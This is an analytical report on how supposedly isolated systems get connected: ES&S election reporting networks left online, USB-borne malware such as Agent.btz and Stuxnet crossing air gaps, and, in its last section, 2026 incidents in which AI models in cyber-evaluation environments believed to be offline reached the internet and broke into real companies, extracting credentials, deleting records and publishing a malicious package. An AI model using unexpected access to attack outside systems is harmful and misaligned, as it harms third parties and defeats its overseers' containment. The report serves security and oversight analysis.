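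Before the election, a computer called the election management system generates passwords, and staff carry them to the scanners on USB drives. After the polls close, each scanner sends its encrypted totals to a file server at the election office, where a firewall admits only machines with a valid password. Every few minutes a reporting computer connects out through the firewall to the server, downloads any new files, decrypts them and adds up the votes. The reporting computer and the election management system share a local network behind the firewall.

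Counties were supposed to connect the firewall and server only for a short test before an election and for the transmission. A county that held three elections a year and connected for four hours each time would be online for 12 hours, or 0.14% of the year. The researchers found that some systems never went offline, and that even those that appeared only around elections tended to stay online for about a month each time, or a quarter of the year for a county with three elections.

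An intruder who took over the file server might be able to send in false unofficial results, which would cause confusion when the official ones differed. The election management system is a more serious target because in some counties it programs the voting machines. Malware on that system could spread to the machines through the USB drives that carry the passwords.

### The search

One of the researchers found the internet address of an ES&S firewall in Rhode Island in a public document. Other documents posted online showed that ES&S combined a particular series of Cisco firewalls, a file-transfer program called Cerberus, and Cisco's software for encrypted connections in these installations. The researchers searched Censys's scan records for addresses with that combination, and repeated the search over the following year to see which systems appeared and disappeared.

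Four of the addresses were registered to county governments in Michigan and Florida. The others were harder to trace because they belonged to internet providers, but the researchers placed all except four in a particular city or region, and the unconfirmed ones appeared to be in counties that used ES&S machines. Robert Graham, who wrote an internet scanning tool, checked the method for Motherboard and found it sound. The method did not work for the next two largest vendors, Dominion and Hart, because their equipment has less distinctive settings and the searches returned thousands of machines unrelated to elections.

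The researchers could see only the firewalls, because federal law forbids probing beyond them. They inferred from ES&S's own diagrams that the election management systems were connected, and the company confirmed that the diagrams showed the correct layout for counties that transmit results. An individual county could still have wired its system differently. One diagram, from a contract proposal in Texas, showed the reporting computer linked to the file server by a route that bypassed the firewall. Gary Weber, an ES&S vice president, said that diagram was wrong.

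The total of 35 probably includes a few systems that no election office used. The researchers suspected that one in Nebraska, where ES&S has its headquarters, and two in Canada were for demonstrations or tests. Excluding them leaves about 32. The true number may be higher because administrators can block scanners. Harri Hursti, another election security specialist, told Motherboard that the search had missed many systems.

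### What "connected" means

ES&S did not dispute that the firewalls were its own. Weber said nothing attached to them was exposed, because nobody could address the election management system from the public internet. ES&S also told Fortune (2019) that its vote-counting machines never connect to the internet and that its election management systems are not permitted online.

ES&S makes its fullest case in *The facts about transmission of unofficial election results*. According to the company, only the file server connects to an outside network, and it sits in a separate segment from the computers that count votes. Those computers can open a connection to the server, but the server can't open one to them. Nobody can change the firewall's settings remotely. In the newest version, the modems use a private mobile network that admits only approved devices, so transmission "does not use the public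 internet", according to ES&S's *Security Bulletin Modeming* (2024).

The first part of this defence holds if the firewall works as specified, because a stranger who finds it then cannot reach the election management system. Graham agreed that a correctly built system would pose no danger. But the protection depends on software that counties were slow to maintain. In 2018, Wisconsin's firewalls went six months without a patch for a critical flaw, partly because changes to certified election equipment need approval. Seven of the file servers the researchers found ran a version of Cerberus that its maker had stopped supporting in January 2017. The rule about who opens the connection also doesn't stop files from coming in. An intruder who controlled the server could choose which files the reporting computer collected, and the system would then depend on that computer to reject false ones.

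The claim that modem transmission is not an internet connection is much weaker for the systems found in 2018 and 2019, because their firewalls had public internet addresses. Censys would not have recorded them otherwise. ES&S called the process an "internet" transmission in a document it gave Rhode Island in 2015. It also advised customers to connect their reporting systems to the internet only when testing or using them. Axios' *Experts press DHS, EAC on wireless links in election machines* (2018) describes a letter in which 30 specialists disputed officials' belief that the modems' networks were separate from the internet.

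Reid Magney, spokesman for the Wisconsin Elections Commission, conceded to Poblete, a reporter for WisPolitics.com, that a scanner is connected to the internet when it sends its results. Michigan's secretary of state, Jocelyn Benson, said the state's election equipment "can and has connected to the internet", according to BloombergQuint's *America Won't Give Up Its Hackable Wireless Voting Machines*.

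The private mobile network is a better answer, but ES&S describes it as its most recent configuration and is still asking states to approve it for every customer that needs it. It therefore doesn't account for the firewalls that were on the public internet in 2018.

ES&S and the researchers largely agreed about how the systems were wired. Kevin Skoglund, the researchers' spokesman, described the election management system as connected to the internet "but behind a firewall", and Weber would have described the same layout. But ES&S considered a computer connected only if an outsider could address it, whereas Skoglund counted any network path, however well guarded. Data crosses an air gap only by hand under the standard definition, so Skoglund was right and ES&S was wrong to call these systems air-gapped. ES&S's narrower claim, that the firewall blocks uninvited traffic, may have been true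 in every county.

### Counties that did not know

Skoglund said that some election offices were unaware that their systems were online. In some cases the vendor had installed everything without oversight, and officials publicly repeated what they had been led to believe. ES&S told Poblete that its technicians had installed and configured the firewalls in all seven Wisconsin counties where the researchers found systems.

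ES&S hands responsibility for the network to the customer after installation, and either side may not fully know how it is set up after that. The company told Motherboard that it kept no record of customers' internet addresses and didn't know how many customers transmitted results. According to Senator Ron Wyden, many county election offices have no cybersecurity specialist. In an October 2018 memo, ES&S recommended that counties unplug the routers between elections, but several Wisconsin counties never received it.

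Milwaukee County's system had been online since September 2018. When Skoglund told the county's election director this in August 2019, she replied that she had learned only the previous week that it should be disconnected between elections, so she may never have believed it was offline. The Waukesha County clerk is a clearer case of assumed isolation. The clerk told Poblete that reports that the county's voting machines were connected were "incorrect", although this answer could have been sincere under ES&S's definition.

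The election-night transmission is a permitted channel because the office asked for it and knows its purpose. Without anyone adding a cable, the link becomes an unrecognised connection if it stays up for the rest of the year while the office believes it is down.

ES&S had also misinformed the public about remote-access software, an older kind of link. In 2018 it denied ever having installed such software on election management systems, but after pressure from Wyden it admitted having done so in at least 300 jurisdictions, as Zetter recounted in Politico in 2020. ES&S's chief executive, Tom Burt, testified at a Committee on House Administration hearing (*2020 Election Security*, 2020) that the company had installed the software from 2000 to 2006 and that no system still in use had it.

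### What happened after the warnings

In August 2018 the researchers reported addresses to the national centre that shares threat information with election officials, and heard nothing more. They had confirmed that four of the addresses, two in Florida and two in Michigan, belonged to election systems. The Florida systems went offline within a week or two, but the Michigan systems were still online a year later.

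In Wisconsin, they reported systems in six counties to Tony Bridges, the state commission's security lead. He told Motherboard he had passed the warning to all six, but the commission later told Poblete that he remembered contacting at least one county and was unsure which. The commission phoned all the affected counties, by then seven, only after Zetter asked about it on 31 July 2019. Six unplugged their routers, and Milwaukee followed after a special election.

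At least 19 of the 35 systems were still online in the week of the article, so no more than 16 had gone offline in about a year. Some of those may have gone offline for other reasons, since Rhode Island's system regularly went offline and came back. In January 2020, Skoglund showed NBC News three systems that were still online after officials had been warned, and the group was still finding new ones.

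In some counties, IT staff took systems offline only by switching off the file server or putting it on standby. The firewall stayed connected to both the internet and the internal network. If the software for encrypted connections was still enabled, it offered another possible way in. Unplugging the router breaks the path, but only until someone plugs it in again for the next election.

There is no evidence that anyone hacked these systems. Magney pointed out that Wisconsin had checked its 2018 results against the paper ballots. The check is good evidence that nobody changed those results, but it would not reveal malware set to act in a later election. Hursti thought that the length of exposure mattered little to a skilled attacker, who might need only two minutes, but that a year online gave less capable attackers a chance.

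### A rough rate

ES&S told Politico in 2020 that in early April it had written to all of its "applicable modem customers (89 in total)" about an unrelated certification problem. That total makes it possible to estimate the share of customers with a system online. If each of the roughly 32 systems found belonged to a different customer, about 36% of these customers had a system online at some point during the search. Counting only the 19 systems still online in August 2019 lowers the share to about 21%. This second figure is closer to a count at one moment, but it dates from after the warnings, so the share may have been higher before them.

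Both figures describe how many customers were connected outside the permitted periods, regardless of whether they believed their systems were offline. The table estimates P(C | B), the chance that a customer who believed its system was offline between elections was wrong. This estimate assumes that every customer without an exposed system correctly believed its system was offline.

| Customers with a system online | If all of them believed it was offline | If half did | If a quarter did |
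|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| 32 | 36% | 22% | 12% |

About 15% is a sensible working figure, with a range of 6% to 36%. It could be too low, because some of the 89 customers may never have transmitted results. If only 45 did, the percentages would roughly double. It could also be too high, since Poblete reports that Wisconsin's nine systems were in only six counties. Counting machines instead of customers would be no more reliable, because the reported counts differ widely. Motherboard reported more than 33,000 ES&S scanners with modems, but the company told NBC News a few months later that 14,000 were in use.

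The failure rate depends even more on which belief is tested than on these numbers. Some officials claimed that results never travelled over the internet, even on election night. By that standard, nearly every office that used the 2018 arrangement was mistaken.

### Rules and practice since 2019

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which oversees federal testing of voting equipment, had certified the DS200 only without a modem. Federal laboratories checked that the transmission equipment worked but did not assess its security, according to Motherboard. ES&S said that states assessed its security instead and gave Wisconsin as an example, but a person familiar with Wisconsin's testing told Motherboard that it did not include a security assessment.

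The correspondence in the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Request to Investigate ES&S for Misrepresentations* (2020) shows that customers could easily have misunderstood whether DS200 machines with modems were federally certified. The commission found that ES&S had advertised the DS200 as fully certified while listing a modem as an option, and ordered it to correct the material and notify customers. ES&S denied intending to mislead. It agreed to send customers with modems a letter asking them to remove the federal certification stickers from those machines. The commission also planned field reviews to check that ES&S had complied.

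On 10 February 2021 the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2021) adopted new guidelines that ban wireless technology in voting systems and require the systems to be air-gapped from other networks. The commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines Version 2.0* (2021) also requires an air gap between voting systems and election reporting systems. In *VVSG 2.0 Dispelling Misinformation* (2020), the commission had explained that the draft ruled out transmitting unofficial results from any system the commission certified.

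These guidelines are voluntary, although at least 38 states use them in some way. A vendor can still have the basic machine certified federally, add a modem, and submit the modified machine to a state for separate approval, as ES&S was already doing. The guidelines also don't ban wireless hardware that is switched off. StateScoop's *Ohio takes tougher line on election tech wireless connectivity* reports that Ohio adopted a stricter policy later in 2021.

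Modem transmission therefore continues. ES&S says that a few states still allow it and that transmissions there use private mobile networks. If those networks are as separate as the company claims, they reduce the exposure, but they also make the 2019 search harder to repeat, because a server with no public address won't appear in Censys. *Real Time Transmission Oversight for the Modern Election Administration* (2026), from the Palm Beach County Supervisor of Elections in Florida, describes a live map on which staff watch each polling site turn from red to green as its results arrive. Every site is red the night before the election, which confirms that no site has sent results yet, but not that the receiving equipment is disconnected.

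## Malware carried on removable media

People have to use removable media to move files into a system with no network connection, and each transfer can introduce malware. The air gap stays intact, so an inspector who traces every cable will find nothing wrong.

A drive that staff use on both isolated and online computers can also carry data out. Malware on the isolated computer copies files to the drive, and the files leave when someone next plugs it into an online computer. This is slow because it depends on a person moving the drive, but a spy can tolerate the delay. Data can also leave through carelessness, as with the drive that a South Korean officer forgot to remove in 2009.

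### Agent.btz in American military networks

In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz spread through classified and unclassified US military networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2010 that the breach began when someone inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He considered it the most serious breach of US military computers up to that time.

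Other accounts give different origins for the infection. The Washington Post reported in 2011 that investigators suspected somebody had used a drive in an internet café in Afghanistan and then in a classified computer. Antipov (2026), in *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, traces the infection to flash drives bought at a nearby stall. The Register's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* (2026) describes pilots who used infected drives to plan missions in Afghanistan. In each account, somebody used a convenient drive for ordinary work, and no intruder had to get near a classified network.

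According to the Post, analysts at the National Security Agency noticed the worm in October 2008, when a copy inside a classified network tried to contact its controllers. Nobody has shown publicly that the worm extracted any classified files. The military banned flash drives that November and relaxed the ban in February 2010. The clean-up took about 14 months. The episode helped persuade the Pentagon to set up US Cyber Command.

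Agent.btz may not have been aimed at the military. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but Wired reported in 2010 that some people who worked on the clean-up had doubts. The worm belonged to a family of fairly ordinary worms that copy themselves to any drive they find.

### Stuxnet and the contractors

Stuxnet's makers built it to damage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the plant replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, roughly a tenth of those installed. A security company in Belarus discovered the worm in June 2010.

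Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. The American security company Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran. In 2014 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky identified the five as firms working in industrial equipment and automation. The first was infected in June 2009. Such firms have ordinary office computers and a reason to bring files into plants like Natanz, so the attackers could infect them and wait for an employee to carry the worm inside.

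Nobody has publicly identified the drive or laptop that carried Stuxnet into the Natanz enrichment plant, and there may have been more than one route. The journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get an earlier version into the plant. Whatever the route, the air gap depended on the honesty and care of the people the plant let across it.

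The worm also spread far beyond its target, which made discovery much more likely. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, most of them in Iran. Malware that spread less widely might have stayed hidden for years.

### Malware built to cross air gaps

In December 2021, the Slovak antivirus company ESET published a review of malware that attacks isolated systems. It found 17 families over 15 years, all of which used USB drives to move data across the gap. Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, who carried out the review, counted only malware with a covert offline channel between an isolated system and the attacker (*Jumping the air gap*, 2022). This excludes ordinary worms that reach an isolated computer by chance.

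The count is a minimum. SecurityWeek notes that the oldest sample dates from 2005, but that researchers first described its family publicly in 2014. If the 2005 date is right (malware authors can forge dates), that family went undescribed for nine years, and others from the same period may still be unknown. Spies also try to avoid notice, which makes their malware harder to find. ESET concluded that all 17 were built for espionage, including Stuxnet, which collected engineering files as well as causing damage.

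At least two campaigns have come to light since the review. ESET found that a group it calls GoldenJackal had stolen information from air-gapped government systems in Europe at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and linked to a group backed by North Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* reports that this group, too, gets in by infecting removable media.

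All 17 families used USB drives, even though ESET's definition would also have included malware that used a radio channel. The exact 95% upper bound on the share of families that use another route is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/17), or 16%. The real bound is somewhat higher, because a few of the families probably share developers and so aren't independent.

### Radio, sound and light

In laboratory tests, researchers have gotten data out of isolated computers in many other ways. SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026) describes a method from Shandong University that makes a video cable give off faint radio signals. The method peaked at 8.1 megabits per second, enough to send a gigabyte in about 16 minutes. Ahmed's *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (2026) describes another method, which sends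 signals through the power supply of USB ports.

Both methods can get data out only from a computer that already has malware on it, and the radio method also needs a receiver nearby. An attacker must therefore first get the malware in, most likely on a USB drive, and a drive can then usually carry the data out too. Few uses of such channels outside laboratories are documented, so estimates of how often isolation fails in practice can leave them out. They deserve more attention from an operator who has reason to distrust a program that was on the isolated system from the start.

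### How often drives bring malware to industrial computers

Malware families built for espionage are rare, but common worms often reach industrial networks. Kaspersky's industrial security team, ICS CERT, reports the share of industrial computers on which the company's software blocked a threat from removable media. These computers all run Windows and include control servers, operator screens and engineers' workstations.

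The earliest figure, 10.9%, comes from Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat Landscape for Industrial Automation Systems in the second half of 2016* (2017). It covers six months, so it isn't comparable with the later quarterly figures. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems. Statistics for H1 2023* (2023) gives 3.4%, and Zawya reports 1.9% for the second half of that year. The quarterly figures in the table start with Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems. Q1 2024* (2024) and continue in its *Dynamics of external and internal threats to industrial control systems. Q2 2025* (2025) and *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems. Q2 2026* (2026).

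| Period | Length | Industrial computers with a blocked threat from removable media |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2016 | Six months | 10.9% |
| January–June 2023 | Six months | 3.4% |
| July–December 2023 | Six months | 1.9% |
| October–December 2023 | Quarter | 1.29% |
| January–March 2024 | Quarter | 1.13% |
| January–March 2025 | Quarter | 0.52% |
| April–June 2025 | Quarter | 0.37% |
| January–March 2026 | Quarter | 0.26% |
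| April–June 2026 | Quarter | 0.24% |

The quarterly share for removable media fell by 81% in two and a half years, while the share for threats from the internet fell by 43%. A change in Kaspersky's customers probably doesn't explain the fall. The United States banned new sales of the company's software in 2024, and the latest report lists only Canada under North America. But North America had one of the lowest overall rates of blocked threats, so losing American computers should have pushed the world average up. Plants may have started to scan drives before use. Or they may have replaced drives with network transfers, in which case part of the fall would reflect fewer air gaps.

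The share of industrial computers on which Kaspersky blocked threats from removable media varies far more between regions than between recent years. In early 2024 it was 5.60% in Africa, 2.46% in South Asia and 1.51% in Central Asia, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems. Regions, Q1 2024* (2024). By the second quarter of 2026 Africa's share had fallen to 1.11%, still the highest of any region and 28 times the 0.04% in Australia and New Zealand. Among the industries Kaspersky compares, electric power had the highest share, at 0.43% worldwide and 1.34% in East Asia. Power companies may depend more on removable drives because they isolate more of their equipment, although the industry also ranks second for threats from the internet.

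These figures probably understate how often malware reaches truly isolated computers. They come from customers who agree to send data to Kaspersky, and a computer that never goes online, even through another machine, can't send any. In the 2016 sample, about half the computers were online regularly or permanently, and others connected no more than once a month. A computer that gets all its files by hand presumably has more drives plugged into it than one with a connection.

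Kaspersky also can't always tell how a threat arrived. In the second quarter of 2025 it attributed threats on 0.37% of computers to removable media. On 8.23% it blocked only "internal" threats, meaning ones it found in memory or on a local, removable or network drive. Some had come from the internet without leaving a clear trace, and others had probably arrived on a drive weeks earlier.

### From computers per quarter to sites per year

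An operator wants to know about a site over a year, which takes a conversion. If q is the share of computers affected per quarter and a site has n of them, the chance of at least one blocked threat in a year is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(4n).

For a site with 50 computers, this chance is 38% (1 − 0.9976^200) at the 2026 world average, 8% at the rate for Australia and New Zealand, and 89% at the rate for Africa.

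The formula assumes that a threat on one computer in one quarter doesn't change the chance of a threat on any other computer or in any other quarter. But one infected drive can carry a threat to several computers in an afternoon, and a site with careless habits usually keeps them from one quarter to the next. The affected computers are therefore concentrated in fewer sites than the formula predicts, so the 38% is too high.

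Kaspersky's figures show how much treating each month as independent can overstate the share of computers affected over a longer period. In late 2016, its software blocked threats of all kinds on 20.1% of industrial computers in an average month. Six independent months would give 74% over the half-year, but the actual figure was 39.2%, because many of the same computers were affected repeatedly. The removable-media data show a similar gap. If the third quarter of 2023 was about as bad as the fourth, independence would give 2.6% for the half-year instead of the reported 1.9%.

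A rough correction is to assume that each infected drive reaches five computers at a site. The average site with 50 computers has 0.12 affected computers per quarter, so 2.4% of sites would be affected each quarter and about 9% each year. The yearly figure would be lower if the same sites tended to be affected every quarter. In the extreme case, where a drive always reaches all 50 computers and the same sites are affected every quarter, the yearly figure would be 0.24%.

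### Honeywell's scanning stations

The American manufacturer Honeywell sells stations that scan drives at the entrance to a plant, like the kiosks in American nuclear plants. Its first report on the stations' detections, in 2018, covered 50 sites, and 44% of them had blocked at least one malicious or suspicious file (95% confidence interval 30% to 59%). This rate is already per site, so it needs no conversion. It is higher than the corrected 9%, but the count includes files that were only suspicious, and the threat was more common in 2018 than it is now.

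Honeywell's best-known yearly figure is the share of detected malware designed to spread by USB. SEQRED's *USB Removable Media Security in ICS Networks* gives 9% for 2019 and 51% for 2024. Honeywell's reports gave 19% for 2020, 37% for 2021 and 52% for 2022, so most of the rise had happened by 2022.

Honeywell's figure is a share of the malware found, so it can rise even when the number of USB threats doesn't. If a station stops 100 threats in one year and 18 in a later year, and nine in each year were designed for USB, the share rises from 9% to 50%. The rise is therefore consistent with the steep fall in Kaspersky's figures. Honeywell also reports that 82% of the malware could disrupt an industrial process, but that doesn't mean any of it did.

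Honeywell counted 1,826 different USB threats in the first quarter of 2025, 124 of them new. It is not possible to calculate a rate per drive from this count without the number of drives scanned. The sites are also unusual because they belong to companies that were worried enough about USB drives to buy a scanner, and Honeywell benefits commercially when other companies share that concern.

Incident reports differ even more on how important drives are. SEQRED cites Honeywell's finding that one in four of the incidents its response team handled involved a USB device. IBM's *X-force 2022 insights* attributes 11% of incidents in industries with control systems to removable media. ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial systems, attributed one of its 290 incidents in the 2016 fiscal year to removable media, but it couldn't determine the cause of 82 others. If all 82 had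 started with a drive, the share would be 29%, so the American count is compatible with both higher figures.

### What people do with a drive they find

An attacker without a contractor to infect can leave drives for people to find. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues tested this by dropping 297 drives on the campus of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign (*Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, 2016). The drives held harmless files that contacted the researchers' server when somebody opened them.

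People picked up 290 of the drives (98%) and opened files on 135 (45%). Someone connected the first drive within six minutes, and the median time to connection was about seven hours. Most survey respondents said they wanted to find the owner. Fewer people opened files on drives with a return address, which fits that explanation.

The 45% is a minimum for the share of drives that were plugged in, because someone could have connected a drive without opening a file. It doesn't measure how often a found drive would reach an isolated system. Students used their own computers, and an employee who would open a found drive at home might never take it into a control room. The method also couldn't have detected a drive plugged into an isolated computer, because that computer couldn't have contacted the server. The experiment shows that an attacker who leaves ten drives near an office can be nearly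 sure that somebody will open one, probably on an online computer. For the malware to reach the isolated system from there, staff would still have to use a second drive on both the online and isolated computers.

### Blocked threats, infections and targeted crossings

Kaspersky and Honeywell count threats that their products blocked. A blocked threat shows that malicious code reached the boundary and, on an isolated computer, that it physically crossed the air gap, but unlike in an infection, the code didn't run. Kaspersky's percentages can't include computers without its software. The company thinks worms often keep spreading from unprotected machines, so the series misses the computers where infections are most likely.

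Most infections are untargeted, meaning that nobody chose the system and built or adapted malware to reach it. According to Kaspersky, most of the worms and viruses on removable media are either variants of threats from around 2010 or modern programs that mine cryptocurrency. Many of the old ones try to contact servers that no longer exist, but they can still crash a control computer or open it to other intruders. Someone new can also take control of an old worm. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) describes one that is delivering new malware seven years after police seized its servers.

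Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that the Japanese army received eight flash drives during earthquake relief in March 2024. Six of them carried malware previously linked to a Chinese hacking group. The army required staff to scan drives on receipt and during use, but nobody noticed the malware until February 2025, when a soldier complained about a slow computer. By then staff had plugged the infected drives into more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. The malware ran for up to 11 months, so this was an infection. It was also a targeted crossing if somebody prepared the drives for the army, but the malware may have simply copied itself onto them earlier.

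An ordinary industrial site with 50 computers has an estimated chance of about 9% a year that a drive brings in malware, though anything from 1% to 40% is plausible. If the site's protection stops 19 out of 20 such threats, its chance of infection is about 0.5% a year. Without protection, it is close to 9%.

There is no comparable rate for targeted crossings, because neither ESET's review nor the later reports give the number of isolated networks that attackers tried to reach. An average would also be misleading, since most factories will never attract malware built to cross their air gap, while a foreign ministry or an enrichment plant should expect somebody to try.

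## AI test environments that were thought to be offline

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that AI models had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been offline. Irregular, which ComplexDiscovery describes as a security-testing company, ran the environments for all three. A configuration mistake had left the environments connected, and some models used the connection to break into the computers of real organisations.

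In the South Korean case, intruders outside the network got in through a forgotten link, whereas in the 2026 cases the program that used the link was already inside and had been given the task of looking for ways into other computers.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a piece of secret information. Developers run them without the filters that block hacking in their released products, to measure everything the model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single defence, the configuration of the test environment. If the environment was misconfigured, little except the model's own training would keep it from breaking into other people's computers.

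### A misunderstanding between laboratory and contractor

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open internet access to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says that neither company knew about it until July. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, and OpenAI (2026) reports that its models were told the same. Irregular ran the environments, so the laboratories were giving assurances about network settings they did not control.

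Neither side has explained what it thought the other had agreed to. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company includes internet access in some tests on purpose, because real attackers have it, and the set-up varies from one test to the next. It now plans a clearer process for recording each set-up and agreeing it with the customer. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for these tests and cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. The public accounts fit either of two explanations, that an engineer may have left the controls off because they thought the customer wanted internet access, or that an engineer in a hurry may have skipped a step that everyone had agreed on.

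The pace of the work makes such mistakes more likely. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, often with different settings. American nuclear plants, by contrast, seldom change their protected networks. If each newly configured test had a 1% chance of running without its isolation controls, the chance that at least one of 50 tests was online would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

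A script inside the environment that tried to reach several internet addresses could have caught the mistake before any model started work. Anthropic says that careful validation of all internet paths would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Checking all paths matters because in one incident the model's own container had direct internet access, while in another the model got online with credentials it found inside the exercise. A check from the starting machine alone might have missed the second path, and a scan from outside would probably have missed both.

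The laboratories could have run this check themselves. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's own containment and its ability to detect unusual behaviour in real time, even though Irregular had made the configuration error.

Irregular argues that the incidents were hard to detect because they happened in a tiny fraction of simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. This is a fair explanation of why reviewers missed a few real attacks in logs full of simulated ones, but not of why nobody noticed the open path to the internet, which existed before the model took its first turn. In one of Anthropic's runs, the model was online by about the 30th of nearly 1,900 actions.

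### Exposure time and discovery

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment through a permitted channel and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Prompted by this, Anthropic searched its own records to check whether its models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed, and found the open path.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
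|---|---|
| January | Earliest known incident at Anthropic, discovered in August |
| April | Earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July |
| Early July | Incident at Meta |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
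| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4–5 August | OpenAI and Meta disclose their incidents |

According to the dates Anthropic gave in July, the exposure lasted 12 to 16 weeks, from April to 23 July. An alignment assessment it published in September described a case from January, which extends the exposure to about six months. The first search had missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access, and staff found them only while gathering material for an outside investigation. The fault could be older still, because a path to the internet can be open for months before a model does something harmful with it.

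These six months measure how long the same kind of fault could recur without anyone noticing. The connection was probably not continuous, because each of the runs involved lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and a test environment needs to exist only while somebody is using it. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, so if the fault persisted from January to late July 2026, it was present for about a third of the programme's existence.

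Lahav said Irregular corrected the fault the same day it was discovered, so nearly all of the exposure came before then. The American election offices were slower, and some of their systems were still online a year after researchers had reported them.

The affected organisations did not report the activity either. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three by the end of July, and neither had detected it. OpenAI, which used the same contractor, did not hear about the problem until six days after Anthropic had stopped its own tests.

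### What harm followed

The most serious harm Anthropic identified in July came from Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs, the model got into one company's systems and extracted credentials, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to the September assessment, records were also deleted. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and then got into a security company's database. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each also broke into third-party systems.

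OpenAI reported that one of its models exploited a real website and used credentials it found there. Irregular identified no impact beyond the site's own data. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. EconoTimes reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed a website's database, while Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the change affected the company's internal systems.

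Adding up the victims each laboratory reported would probably count one of them more than once. A company name that Irregular invented for one exercise happened to match a real domain. Opus 4.7 attacked the company with that name, OpenAI's model attacked a site whose name matched its fictional target, and Irregular says models from several customers targeted the same domain.

The matching name made models more likely to use an open network path, but it did not make such paths more common. With a different name, the path would have been just as open, but fewer models would have had an obvious real target to reach through it. Laboratories that check only for harm would have taken longer to discover that the path was open.

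### What six runs in 141,006 measure

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". It found three incidents involving six runs, a rate of 4.3 runs per 100,000 (exact 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 9.3).

That interval assumes the runs were independent, but four of the six used the same scenario and attacked the same company. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs gives a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.4 to 6.2. That interval is also too narrow, because all three incidents depended on mistakes at one contractor.

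The January case brings the total to four incidents in seven runs, but it can't be added to the first estimate because it came from transcripts that the first search missed, and Anthropic hasn't published how many of those there were. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Dividing seven by 481 million would give 1.5 per 100 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the first estimate. The difference comes almost entirely from the denominator, which includes training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking.

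All these figures measure harmful use of an open path, not prevalence. The two are related by

harmful runs / all runs = (share of runs with an open path) × (chance of harmful use when the path is open).

Anthropic has published enough information to estimate the left-hand side. The table shows what the chance of harmful use would be for different shares of open runs.

| Share of the 141,006 runs with an open path | Runs with an open path | Harmful use per open run |
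|---|---|---|
| 100% | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 10% | 14,101 | 1 in 2,350 |
| 1% | 1,410 | 1 in 235 |
| 0.1% | 141 | 1 in 24 |

The published count is consistent with every row of the table. If nearly all the runs had an open path to the internet, isolation almost always failed and models rarely used the access to do harm. If only one run in a thousand had one, isolation was fairly reliable, but a model that got online was quite likely to attack somebody.

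Anthropic may have the records to narrow down how often test environments thought to be offline were connected. Its wider search first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for closer reading. A transcript can contain a web address without any connection, so 1.9% isn't the rate of internet access. But someone could check the flagged cybersecurity runs and count how many were online.

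Prevalence could also be measured per environment instead of per run. The result might be very different, because one badly configured environment can serve thousands of runs. The three incidents disclosed in July involved three different fictional scenarios, so at least three scenarios were not isolated. That would be at least 30% if Irregular had supplied Anthropic with ten scenarios, or at least 3% if it had supplied a hundred. Neither company has published how many scenarios there were.

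### Irregular's findings and the METR investigation

In its own account, published in August, Irregular reported that the incidents occurred in "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations", or under 10 per 100,000. This is consistent with Anthropic's rate, but Irregular doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of simulations, or the number of environments that had the fault.

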